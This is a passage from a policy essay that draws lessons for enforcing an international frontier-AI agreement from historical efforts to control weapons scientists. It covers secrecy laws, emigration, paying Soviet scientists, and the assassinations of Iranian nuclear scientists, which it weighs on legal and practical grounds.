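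| Case | What the government controlled | What people could carry | What happened | Does the control explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British scientists after 1946 | Information | Separate parts of a bomb design | Britain tested a bomb in 1952 | Only slightly, since plutonium set the pace |
| Gernot Zippe, released by Moscow in 1956 | When he could leave | A simple, reliable centrifuge | The design spread in the West | No, because his knowledge had not aged |
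| Qian Xuesen, held until 1955 | His access to secrets, then his departure | Training and leadership | He ran China's missile research | Partly, since losing access made him leave |
| A. Q. Khan, who left the Netherlands in 1975 | Access to documents | Incomplete plans and supplier contacts | Pakistan enriched uranium | Partly, since lax enforcement let him copy plans |
| Soviet weapons scientists after 1991 | Pay | Weapons experience | Few known sales of secrets | Possibly, but the evidence is mostly about intentions |

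### Secrecy and the British bomb

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category of "restricted data" covering atomic weapons, the production of fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the use of that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the start unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States faced up to 20 years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it. The FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who needed access. The Act's secrecy rules covered information in any form, including what scientists remembered, but did not forbid scientists to leave the country.

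The Act also ended the wartime partnership with Britain. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how the bill originally offered some prospect of scientific exchange with other countries. In February 1946, while the bill was in Congress, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information".

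By then British scientists had brought home what they knew from the Manhattan Project, though none had a complete picture because General Groves had limited their roles. When William Penney took charge of designing a British bomb in 1947, one of his first steps was to combine all their notes in a single document, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017). The bomb they tested in October 1952 followed the American plutonium design. Dividing up secret work therefore protects it less when a whole group leaves and can compare notes, and the same would be true if twenty researchers left an AI company for the same country.

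The Act probably did little to delay Britain's design of the weapon. Britain's first production reactor started up in 1950 and was producing usable plutonium only by 1952, so the designers would have had to wait for the plutonium anyway. American help with the reactors might have saved more time, though Britain was also very short of money.

Exclusion also strengthened Britain's reasons for building a bomb. In September 1945 Britain made contingency plans to produce plutonium, but it secretly decided to build a weapon only in January 1947, after the Act had displaced the wartime agreements. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. A state that keeps developing frontier AI and shuts out its allies' researchers could similarly give those allies a reason to abandon a promise to forgo it.

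Washington soon had to agree to a limited exchange of information with Britain, because the American programme was short of uranium and Britain was receiving half of what the Congo shipped. The exposure of Klaus Fuchs in 1950 ended hopes of a joint programme. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

### German specialists and a waiting period that failed

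Washington and Moscow both wanted Germany's weapons experts, partly to keep them from each other. The American programme, Paperclip, brought about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to the United States by 1959, including Wernher von Braun and more than 100 of his rocket engineers. In October 1946 Soviet forces rounded up more than 2,000 specialists and took them to the Soviet Union with their families. Most worked on aircraft, rockets and other military technology. A smaller group, some of them volunteers, had gone in 1945 to work on the Soviet atomic project.

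This competition failed to deny expertise to either side. There were enough experienced Germans for both, and each soon had long-range missiles. The Soviet Union kept most of its German rocket engineers apart from its own design teams, learned what it could from them, and had sent nearly all of them home by the mid-1950s.

The Soviet Union was more careful with scientists who had worked on the atomic project. It usually moved them to unclassified work for a few years before letting them leave, so that their knowledge would be out of date. This did not work with Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist whom the Soviets had taken prisoner and put to work on gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a fast-moving cylinder, which pushes the heavier uranium-238 outwards and leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. The Manhattan Project had given up on the method in 1944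 because its machines kept breaking down.

*Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) lists the three changes that made the centrifuge reliable. The rotor spun on the tip of a needle, with almost no friction. Loose bearings let it settle into its natural balance instead of forcing it to turn around a fixed axis. Electromagnetic fields drove it, as in an electric motor. None of these changes needed special materials, and engineers had known most of the principles since around 1900.

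Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and soon explained the gas centrifuge design in Europe and the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), the Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington for a briefing in early 1957 and recruited him the next year to rebuild the machine at the University of Virginia. His progress reports were apparently unclassified. In 1960 American officials tried to make the technology secret again, but West German and Dutch engineers were working on it openly, and Brazil had already bought several machines.

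A waiting period makes knowledge obsolete only if others surpass it in the meantime. Zippe was still ahead when he was released, because the Americans had largely abandoned centrifuges and German designs were much more complicated than his. Under a worldwide halt to frontier AI, a rule that kept researchers in unrelated jobs for two years would likewise do little to make their knowledge obsolete, because nobody would be allowed to improve on it.

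### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American military mission and questioned von Braun. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

In June 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, because it believed he had been a communist, which he denied. He could no longer do much of his work, and he decided to go back to China. Officials then seized his luggage, locked him up for about two weeks and confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years. They had ordered his deportation, but they would not let him go until his knowledge was out of date. He sailed in September 1955, after talks between American and Chinese diplomats in Geneva. China had released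 11 captured American airmen that summer.

China put Qian Xuesen in charge of its first missile research institute in 1956. The country launched a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

The delay cut Qian off from secret American work, but he went on teaching at the California Institute of Technology and published a textbook on control engineering in 1954. China most needed someone to train engineers and organize a new field, and he could still do that after five years. China also had Soviet blueprints and advisers until 1960, so it would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps later.

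Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had wanted to keep Qian in the United States, later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the country ever did. Qian's citizenship application suggests that he would otherwise have stayed, in which case the government lost him by trying to protect its secrets. A state that treated its AI researchers as suspects might lose some of them in the same way.

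Deng Jiaxian earned a doctorate in physics at Purdue University in Indiana in 1950, left for China without difficulty within days, and later led the theoretical design of China's first nuclear weapons. He was 26 and had done no secret work, so American officials had no obvious reason to stop him.

### A. Q. Khan and Kemp's centrifuge builders

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took secrets with him when he returned to Pakistan. In 1972 he had joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Urenco is a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. The Dutch controlled access through security clearances. Khan had only a limited clearance, but he still visited Urenco's plant at Almelo and translated German centrifuge documents there.

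After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan offered to help Pakistan's prime minister. His employer grew suspicious and moved him to less sensitive work in 1975. That December he travelled to Pakistan and did not return to his job. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly served.

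Pakistan enriched uranium with centrifuges based on the stolen designs, and Khan later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues almost the opposite of the apparent lesson that one person can give a state the bomb. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and didn't explain why Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue the plans, and needed a network of foreign suppliers because it could not make the parts itself. By R. Scott Kemp's estimate, which Montgomery cites, the Pakistani design took six years to complete. States that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average.

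Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides the strongest evidence against relying on controls over technology or experts. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or controlled imports. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied the history of 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts Kemp's count of states that built enrichment facilities without outside help at 13 of 20. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

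An American project showed that a small team could build centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission asked the company Union Carbide to build a fast centrifuge and a small cascade, a set of linked machines that each enrich the gas a little further. A team of no more than 15 people did so within 15 months and made all the components in-house.

However, that team started from the Soviet design that Zippe had brought to America. The phrase "without outside help" is therefore slightly misleading for later programmes that could read about his work. They may have had no foreign adviser, but one migrant had already put a workable design on paper, which reduced other states' need for people like him.

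In 1964 Union Carbide also estimated how much time such knowledge would save a country building a plant. It judged that an advanced industrial country would need eight years by itself, but five if it had some technical knowledge of American developments. A country with less industry would need nine years by itself and seven with that knowledge.

Khan's case is a poor test of that estimate, because his plans were bad and Pakistan was building a more complicated machine than the ones in Kemp's two-year average. Pakistan might have enriched uranium sooner without him. But *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* describes Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as unable to make centrifuges by themselves and therefore dependent on illicit procurement. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of states. Kemp's independent builders include Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering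 industries, while states that bought from smugglers tended to have weaker ones. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not run a research programme well enough to succeed. He also does not want to abolish export controls, which still make it harder to build the most efficient machines.

Khan's customers were also much easier to track than a state that built its own machines would have been. Because they used the same parts, intelligence agencies that had infiltrated the network could learn about several programmes at once. In 2003 the agencies traced components from the factory to a ship bound for Libya.

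Kemp's finding applies better to AI methods than to AI hardware. Centrifuges became easier to make as ordinary machine tools improved, whereas very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The comparison suggests that controlling a few experts stops mattering once someone has published a good method. It also suggests that a recruit with partial knowledge could lead a state that has forgone frontier AI into an expensive mistake, such as copying a training system designed for chips it does not have.

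### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists became poor. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, state funding for science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Western governments worried that states seeking weapons would offer the scientists jobs.

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began funding projects in 1994. Groups of weapons scientists proposed civilian research. When the centre accepted a proposal, it paid the scientists directly so that their institutes and the tax authorities could not take a share.

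The United States also offered to take in some scientists. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 allowed up to 750 experts in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced fields to immigrate without the job offer that such visas normally required. The law lasted four years, and Congress revived it in 2002 with a limit of 950. These limits were small compared with the tens of thousands of people who had worked on Soviet weapons. The approach suited a country that already had nuclear weapons and did not mind gaining experts. If a state still developing frontier AI gave visas to researchers from a state that had promised to forgo it, the visas would speed up the work the promise was meant to prevent.

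For a decade there was little evidence on whether the payments worked. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) then reported a survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. About 21 per cent said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12 per cent among grant recipients and 25 per cent among the others.

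With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. (The two rates average 18.5 per cent rather than 21, perhaps because the researchers adjusted them for other differences.) But the grants may not have caused the gap. Scientists who win foreign grants tend to have better contacts and more choices, and might have been less tempted by jobs in Iran or North Korea anyway. Ball and Gerber also asked only about intentions, and scientists who would consider a job may never take it. The centre whose programme they were evaluating paid for the survey.

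The survey also left out some of the people who mattered most, the staff of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, because the atomic energy ministry that ran the laboratories did not let the researchers into its institutes. A study by Valentin Tikhonov, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2001, did cover closed nuclear cities. Fourteen per cent of the specialists surveyed wanted to work outside Russia, and 6 per cent said they would go anywhere.

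Ball and Gerber also found that most of the scientists favoured some control over weapons researchers' right to work abroad. This finding is more encouraging for anyone designing limits on AI researchers, because it shows that the people such rules affect do not always oppose them.

American auditors doubted that the money was reaching the right people. In 2001 Congress's investigative office, now called the Government Accountability Office, reported that the science centres paid for part-time work and did not monitor what scientists did the rest of the time. In 2007 it examined a separate Department of Energy programme with a similar aim. Of about 6,450 people paid under 97 projects, more than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 15 per cent had been born in 1970 or later, too late to have had much of a career in Soviet weapons work. Officials at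 ten of the 22 institutes that the auditors contacted said they did not need the money to survive.

Some of this may have been hard to avoid, because a civilian project needs technicians and young researchers as well as former bomb designers. But it means the number of people paid is a bad measure of how many risky departures a programme prevented. A fund for idle AI researchers would have the same problem, since companies would have good reason to describe ordinary programmers as frontier experts.

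Such a fund would also have to match much higher salaries. Paying $500,000 a year to each of the 5,000 technical staff in Scher and colleagues' estimate would cost $2.5 billion a year. Governments could afford that, but it might not retain the few hundred people whom a foreign company would pay many times as much.

The Moscow centre also depended on Russia's consent. In 2010 Russia announced that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, Russian scientists were unable to protect the centre, partly because the security services had grown more influential and the nuclear industry was commercially successful. Russia had less reason to let foreigners pay its experts once it could pay them itself.

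### Teaching, and what the treaty leaves out

A state can also acquire expertise by sending students abroad. Parrish and Robinson (2000) called this "brain drain through training" and thought it was replacing emigration as the main concern in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 through Resolution 1737. Paragraph 17 called on all states to prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals, on their own territory or by their citizens elsewhere, in subjects that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or to missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The wording was weaker than in much of the resolution, because the Council "called upon" states to act instead of deciding that they "shall". The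 paragraph also left each government to decide which courses were dangerous.

From 2008 the Netherlands, where Khan had got his secrets, barred all Iranian nationals from certain master's courses and nuclear sites unless they had an exemption. Iranian students and academics sued, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the measure was unlawful discrimination because the government had not justified treating people differently based on nationality alone.

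The Council ended Resolution 1737 in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed a "snapback" of the old sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. Britain, France and Germany started that process in August 2025, and the resolution came back into force a month later, including the paragraph on teaching. Iran, Russia and China rejected the snapback as legally invalid, so an Iranian student refused a place on a nuclear engineering course in Germany might still be able to take one in Russia.

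The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most of these measures were meant to support, has no clause on where scientists may live, study or work. Under Article I, the five recognized nuclear powers may not help any other state make nuclear weapons. Article II forbids the other parties to make such weapons or to seek or receive help in making them. A government that sent its bomb designers to advise another state would probably violate Article I, but a scientist who emigrated without the government's help would not put it in breach. The treaty's inspections cover nuclear material, and Article IV encourages the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful purposes.

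The treaty can leave scientists unrestricted partly because no state can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but limiting them would not stop AI methods from improving, so the draft by Scher and colleagues covers research too.

### Helpers nobody noticed

Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, judged that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders or handymen. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with high explosives from about 1996 to 2002. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. If the agency was right, he had been in Iran for about four years when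 Schweitzer's book came out.

Known cases are a biased sample because they leave out people who sold their skills without being noticed. In late 1992 Russian officials stopped about 60 missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Smaller groups might never have made the news. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that about 300 scientists from the main Soviet biological weapons organization emigrated, and that nobody knows how many went to countries of concern. It also describes a former laboratory director who offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992, which is known because he wrote about it in his memoirs.

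Even a low rate of unnoticed departures could matter. If 50,000 people had useful weapons knowledge and one in a thousand sold it, that would be 50 people, enough for three centrifuge teams the size of Union Carbide's. A survey of 600 people would probably include none of them.

Successful controls can be just as hard to see. A scientist who turns down a foreign offer because a grant covers their living costs doesn't make the news, and neither does one who never receives an offer because a secrecy rule hid what they knew. Khan and Qian are famous because the programmes they led succeeded. Kemp's list has a milder version of the same problem, since it may omit states that tried to build centrifuges in secret and gave up early.

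Sheehan and Zhuang avoided much of this bias by starting from a fixed list of AI researchers. No such public list exists for Soviet weapons scientists. A state that promised to forgo frontier AI could make a confidential list of its AI researchers before the promise took effect, while companies still knew who had worked on their largest training runs.

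## Killing and coercing scientists: Iran and earlier campaigns

A confidential list of AI researchers would help inspectors, but it would also help a government that wanted to kill the researchers. States have attacked weapons scientists since the Second World War. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by two political scientists, describes a data set of nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which foreign states captured, threatened, injured or killed nuclear scientists. At least four countries were responsible, and the scientists worked on nine national nuclear programmes.

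In December 1944 American intelligence sent an armed agent to hear Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich, with orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. The agent decided it was not. Germany had chosen in 1942 not to fund an industrial programme, so killing Heisenberg would have delayed very little. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, sees such plans as acts of desperation by states that can find no military or diplomatic answer to a threat to their existence.

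### The killings in Iran

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men linked to Iran's nuclear programme: Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. The physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a bomb in November 2010 and became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization the next year.

Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the killings. The American government denied involvement, but some of its officials reportedly told journalists that Israel was responsible. Israel neither confirmed nor denied responsibility. Iran's televised confessions are poor evidence, because the authorities later cleared one of the men who confessed, and he said they had tortured him. Even so, Israel probably carried out the killings.

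Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons programme in the early 2000s, died in an ambush outside Tehran in November 2020. Iran again blamed Israel, as do most outside experts, and Israel again did not formally claim responsibility.

Israel did claim the killings of June 2025. They were part of a 12-day war in which Israel and the United States also bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IDF (2025), Israel's military, announced nine deaths on 14 June and later published a list of 11 names. Israel's ambassador to France put the number at 14 or more, according to Leicester's *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* added eight people named in Iranian media, bringing the total to 19, but found no evidence that any of the eight had worked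 on nuclear weapons. One was the wife of a man on the Israeli list, and another was an AI expert who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded.

A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026, and in mid-June the two sides announced a deal to halt it. Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said during the fighting that Israel had killed more nuclear scientists. In July he claimed that Israel had killed 20 over the past year, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *以总理称杀死伊朗20名核专家* (2026). If that total includes the 14 from June 2025, about six died in 2026, but he may have been counting differently.

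### German rocket engineers in Egypt

Most of the Iranian victims had made their careers at home, so a better parallel for mobile AI researchers is the German rocket engineers who went to work for Egypt. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from a book by the journalist Ronen Bergman, describes how several veterans of the Nazi rocket programme felt underused in West Germany and offered their services to President Nasser in 1959. Three of them moved to Egypt in late 1961 and recruited about 35 experienced Germans by offering huge salaries and luxurious housing.

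Egypt displayed its rockets in July 1962, which surprised Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Over the following months Mossad threatened and attacked the Germans and their associates. Heinz Krug, who ran the group's supply company in Munich, disappeared that September. Bergman writes that Mossad abducted him, interrogated him in Israel and killed him. One parcel bomb killed five Egyptian workers. In March 1963 the Swiss authorities arrested two agents for threatening an engineer's daughter. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion wanted good relations with West Germany. He forced out the head of Mossad, Isser Harel, and the attacks largely stopped.

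News reports from the time cast doubt on some accounts that the Germans had left by the end of 1963. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There*, published after a Swiss court had convicted the two agents, reported that Germans in Cairo said about 500 of them were still working on rockets and jets, and that two people applied for every job that opened. They had reason to exaggerate how secure they felt, but clearly many had stayed.

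Later reports describe a larger departure. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets*, at least 80 scientists returned to West Germany within five months. The report gives three reasons: a quarrel between Cairo and Bonn over West Germany's decision to open diplomatic relations with Israel, Egypt's shortage of hard currency to pay salaries, and money from the German government and German industry. It does not mention threats. Judging by the quarrel, the scientists left in about 1965, two years after Harel resigned.

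The timing suggests that pay and job offers did more than violence. Fear may still have helped, since a frightened engineer is more likely to accept a job at home. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* quotes Bergman's view that nearly all the scientists took the German offers "perhaps in fear for their lives". The attacks may also have pushed the West German government to make the offers. Riegler (2016) found in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahle* that West Germany and Austria had been passive when Israel complained about their citizens in Egypt.

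But the violence also gave the engineers a reason to stay. Krug had vanished in Munich, and a gunman had shot at another expert in the German town of Lörrach, so a guarded compound in Egypt may have seemed safer. Wolfgang Pilz, one of the engineers' leaders, wanted a guarantee of safety before he would go home, but the West German government said it could not give one, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Bonn Refuses to Guarantee Safety of German Scientists Leaving Egypt*. Pilz eventually left after refusing to renew his contract.

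Egypt never got a working missile force from the project. The missiles' guidance systems barely worked even while the Germans were there, so their departure may have ended a programme that was already failing. Mossad's own historians were unsure that the campaign had been worthwhile. Oren (2022), in *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, summarizes a 184-page study that the agency wrote in the early 1980s and recently released. The study suggests that Israel may have exaggerated the affair's importance, and records that Harel gave spying on Arab states a lower priority in order to pursue the Germans.

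### What enrichment figures show

Supporters of the killings in Iran say they delayed the country's programme by years. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Bergman that killing scientists had been the most effective way of stopping the programme, partly because it frightened others into leaving. Israel's ambassador told Leicester that the deaths of June 2025 had set Iran back "by a number of years". The analyst Lova Rinel, quoted in Arab News, thought the killings "more symbolic than strategic" because Iran still had a programme.

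The best figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which measures Iran's enriched uranium. Power reactors typically use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bombs about 90 per cent. Most of the work of enrichment comes early, so uranium at 60 per cent needs little further work to reach weapons grade. The table compares the agency's figures before and after each wave. The figures for 2010 to 2012 are weights of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, and the later figures are weights of the uranium alone.

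| Killings | Before | Afterwards | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four scientists, 2010–2012 | Iran produced about 88 kg of low-enriched material a month in 2009 | About 141 kg a month during the killings, and 234 kg a month from then until November 2013 | Computer sabotage, tighter sanctions, more centrifuges |
| Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | A stock of 2,443 kg, none of it above 5 per cent | A year later, 2,490 kg, including 114 kg at up to 20 per cent and 18 kg at up to 60 per cent | The US had left the nuclear deal; explosions at the Natanz plant; a new Iranian law |
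| At least 11 scientists, June 2025 | 409 kg at up to 60 per cent in mid-May, and an estimated 441 kg when the war began | In November 2025 inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for five months | Bombing of the enrichment plants |

Iran enriched uranium faster or to higher levels after the killings of 2010 to 2012 and of Fakhrizadeh. This does not prove that the killings failed or that they provoked Iran. Iran might have enriched even faster without them, and other factors also affected its output. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action by early 2010, so some of the later growth was recovery. Sanctions made parts harder to buy, while Tehran raised output by choosing to install more centrifuges.

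Fakhrizadeh's death had a more visible political effect. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 per cent and a cut in inspections if sanctions stayed in place. The bill already existed, so the killing probably sped it up. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent the following April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

Enrichment is also the wrong measure for most of the victims. The Institute for Science and International Security found that, of the 11 on Israel's list, six were experts in explosives and four in neutron initiators, which start a bomb's chain reaction. Only two had worked on centrifuges, and only in theory. Their deaths could have delayed weapon design without changing the enrichment figures. Nobody outside Iran has a comparable measure of progress on design, and the IAEA had found no credible sign of organized weapons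 work after 2009.

The largest measured cut in Iran's stock of enriched uranium came from diplomacy. Israel reportedly stopped the killings around 2013 because the Obama administration wanted to negotiate. Under the deal that followed, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material to Russia in December 2015. It kept its stock within the agreed limit until 2019, a year after the United States withdrew from the deal.

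### Organizers, successors and inspectors

Iranian officials said in 2025 that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. But the president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of them had worked, said that filling the gap would take time. The 11 men on Israel's list were 60 on average, and ten had university posts, so they had had decades to train successors. When Iran scaled down its weapons programme in 2003, Ali-Mohammadi and another physicist, Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, urged colleagues to preserve their knowledge by documenting everything they had done.

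The Institute nevertheless expects this loss to last longer than earlier ones. Israel killed more people at once, destroyed a copy of the programme's archive, and warned other scientists that they would die if they worked on weapons. The project was very secret, so perhaps only a few people knew how all the parts fitted together. Those people would be the hardest to replace, for the reasons MacKenzie and Spinardi gave when they argued that the bomb could be uninvented.

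Israel listed Iran's 100 leading nuclear scientists and chose about a dozen to kill, according to L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented operation'*, which summarizes an investigation by the Washington Post and the American broadcaster PBS. Waldinger's study found that German university departments that lost a similar share of their scientists suffered lasting harm, which suggests a moderate loss for Iran. But the study measured academic publications, and a state can direct its best remaining people to a weapons project in a way that a university cannot.

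By March 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, Israel's military said Iran had begun to restore parts of its weapons work. Israel had an interest in making this claim because it was again bombing Iranian sites. If the claim was right, Iran had found people to do the work within nine months. Anyone measuring the effect of the killings now has to separate it from the effect of a much larger war. Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, reports about $1.9 billion of damage to research and higher education in *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the head of the IAEA doubted even this war could entirely eliminate the programme.

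Killing scientists can also make a programme harder to inspect. Inspectors need to identify and interview its experts, but a government that fears assassins has good reason to hide them. Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking scientists' names, which the agency denies. Iran cut inspections in February 2021 under the law it passed after Fakhrizadeh's death, and suspended cooperation in July 2025 in response to the bombing as well as the killings. Tobey warned in 2012 that assassinations would make a covert programme harder to monitor. A delay of a year or two may not be worth the weaker monitoring, because outsiders who cannot see the programme cannot tell when the delay is over.

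### Whether a weapons scientist is a civilian

In wartime, international humanitarian law lets armies attack enemy fighters but not civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. A scientist who belongs to the armed forces is therefore a lawful target even at home, but a civilian does not become a fighter by working for a defence ministry. Abbasi-Davani joined Iran's Revolutionary Guards, part of the country's armed forces, after the 1979 revolution, though this does not settle his status in 2025.

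The civilian scientists' protection from attack depends on how directly they took part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act must cause harm in a single step to count as direct participation. Designing or making weapons usually fails this test, because someone else must still decide to use them. A few experts the committee consulted were unsure that this should protect a scientist whose knowledge might decide a war, and mentioned the nuclear scientists of the Second World War.

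Even when the target is lawful, an attacker must not cause civilian deaths that are excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. L'Orient Today reports that the Washington Post and Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, confirmed 71 civilian deaths in five strikes on scientists. Jewish World Review, which reprinted the Post's article, has "71 civilian casualties", a term that can include the injured. Most were probably deaths, since the checks relied partly on death notices and cemetery records. One strike on a housing complex killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. If the scientists' deaths brought only a modest delay, that toll is hard to defend as proportionate.

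Outside war, the much stricter rules of human rights law apply. A state may kill only when necessary to protect someone from an imminent threat to life, and a scientist driving to work poses no such threat. When Fakhrizadeh was killed, Agnès Callamard, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, said that killing someone abroad outside an armed conflict violates human rights law. The same objection applies to the killings of 2010 to 2012, unless Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, as some defenders would argue.

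### Preventing a worse harm

Defenders of the killings mainly point to the harm a nuclear bomb could do. Gujarat Samachar's *Israel confirms killing 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in targeted strikes* (2025) reports the Israeli ambassador as saying that the scientists were killed for their part in making nuclear weapons, not for knowing physics. On this view, someone who knowingly helps prepare a mass killing loses some of the protection that other civilians have. A simple calculation can make the argument look strong. If killing ten people lowered by one percentage point the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000, it would save 1,000 lives on average.

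The calculation depends on the probability of an attack, and nobody knows whether killing scientists raises or lowers that probability, or by how much. The two Georgia Tech political scientists think that such killings may increase a country's desire for nuclear weapons. If the killings raised the chance of an attack by one percentage point, the same calculation would give 1,000 additional deaths. The enrichment record is consistent with either effect, which seriously weakens a justification that relies on consequences.

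The scientists may also have had little choice. Hecker and Milani point out in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that Iran's own government has also threatened and imprisoned them. In 2011, Iranian authorities arrested Omid Kokabee, an Iranian physicist studying in Texas, while he was visiting home. He was sentenced to ten years in prison and said this was punishment for refusing to do military research. If scientists can be imprisoned for refusing, their work on a weapon is weaker evidence that they deserve to die for it.

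Other states could use the same defence against Israel and the United States, which also have nuclear weapons scientists. The historian Michael Burleigh, who said he would shed no tears for the Iranian scientists, admitted that he could not think of much of an argument against Iran doing the same.

### Enforcing an AI agreement

In published proposals for enforcing limits on AI, the most forceful measures target hardware. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow action against chips and data centres as a last resort. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage AI projects, if necessary with physical attacks on data centres. They suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

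The record in Iran adds practical reasons for that choice to the moral ones. A state that lost its data centres would struggle to replace the chips. If its researchers were killed, it would still have their code, logs and model weights, and AI agents could continue some of the research.

The legal case for attacking AI researchers would also be weaker than it was for Iran's weapons scientists. Most of these researchers work for private companies on products that civilians use. A state that moved them into a secret military laboratory to protect them would make it easier for an enemy to call them lawful targets. AI researchers also come from many countries, so an attack on one team could kill citizens of several states, perhaps including the attacker's own.

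Threats would also undermine verification. The interviews and whistleblower channels that Scher proposes depend on inspectors being able to find experts who are willing to talk. A forgoing state that expected other governments to kill its researchers would be less willing to give inspectors their names.

The Egyptian case suggests that if a forgoing state's researchers joined a secret project abroad, the state should offer them good jobs at home and a safe way back. West Germany offered Pilz's team work but would not guarantee their safety. Later governments made such offers more systematically, using payments and visas for Soviet scientists. An AI researcher who had broken the law by joining a secret project abroad would also want protection from prosecution.

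## Licensing access by nationality: the US deemed-export rule

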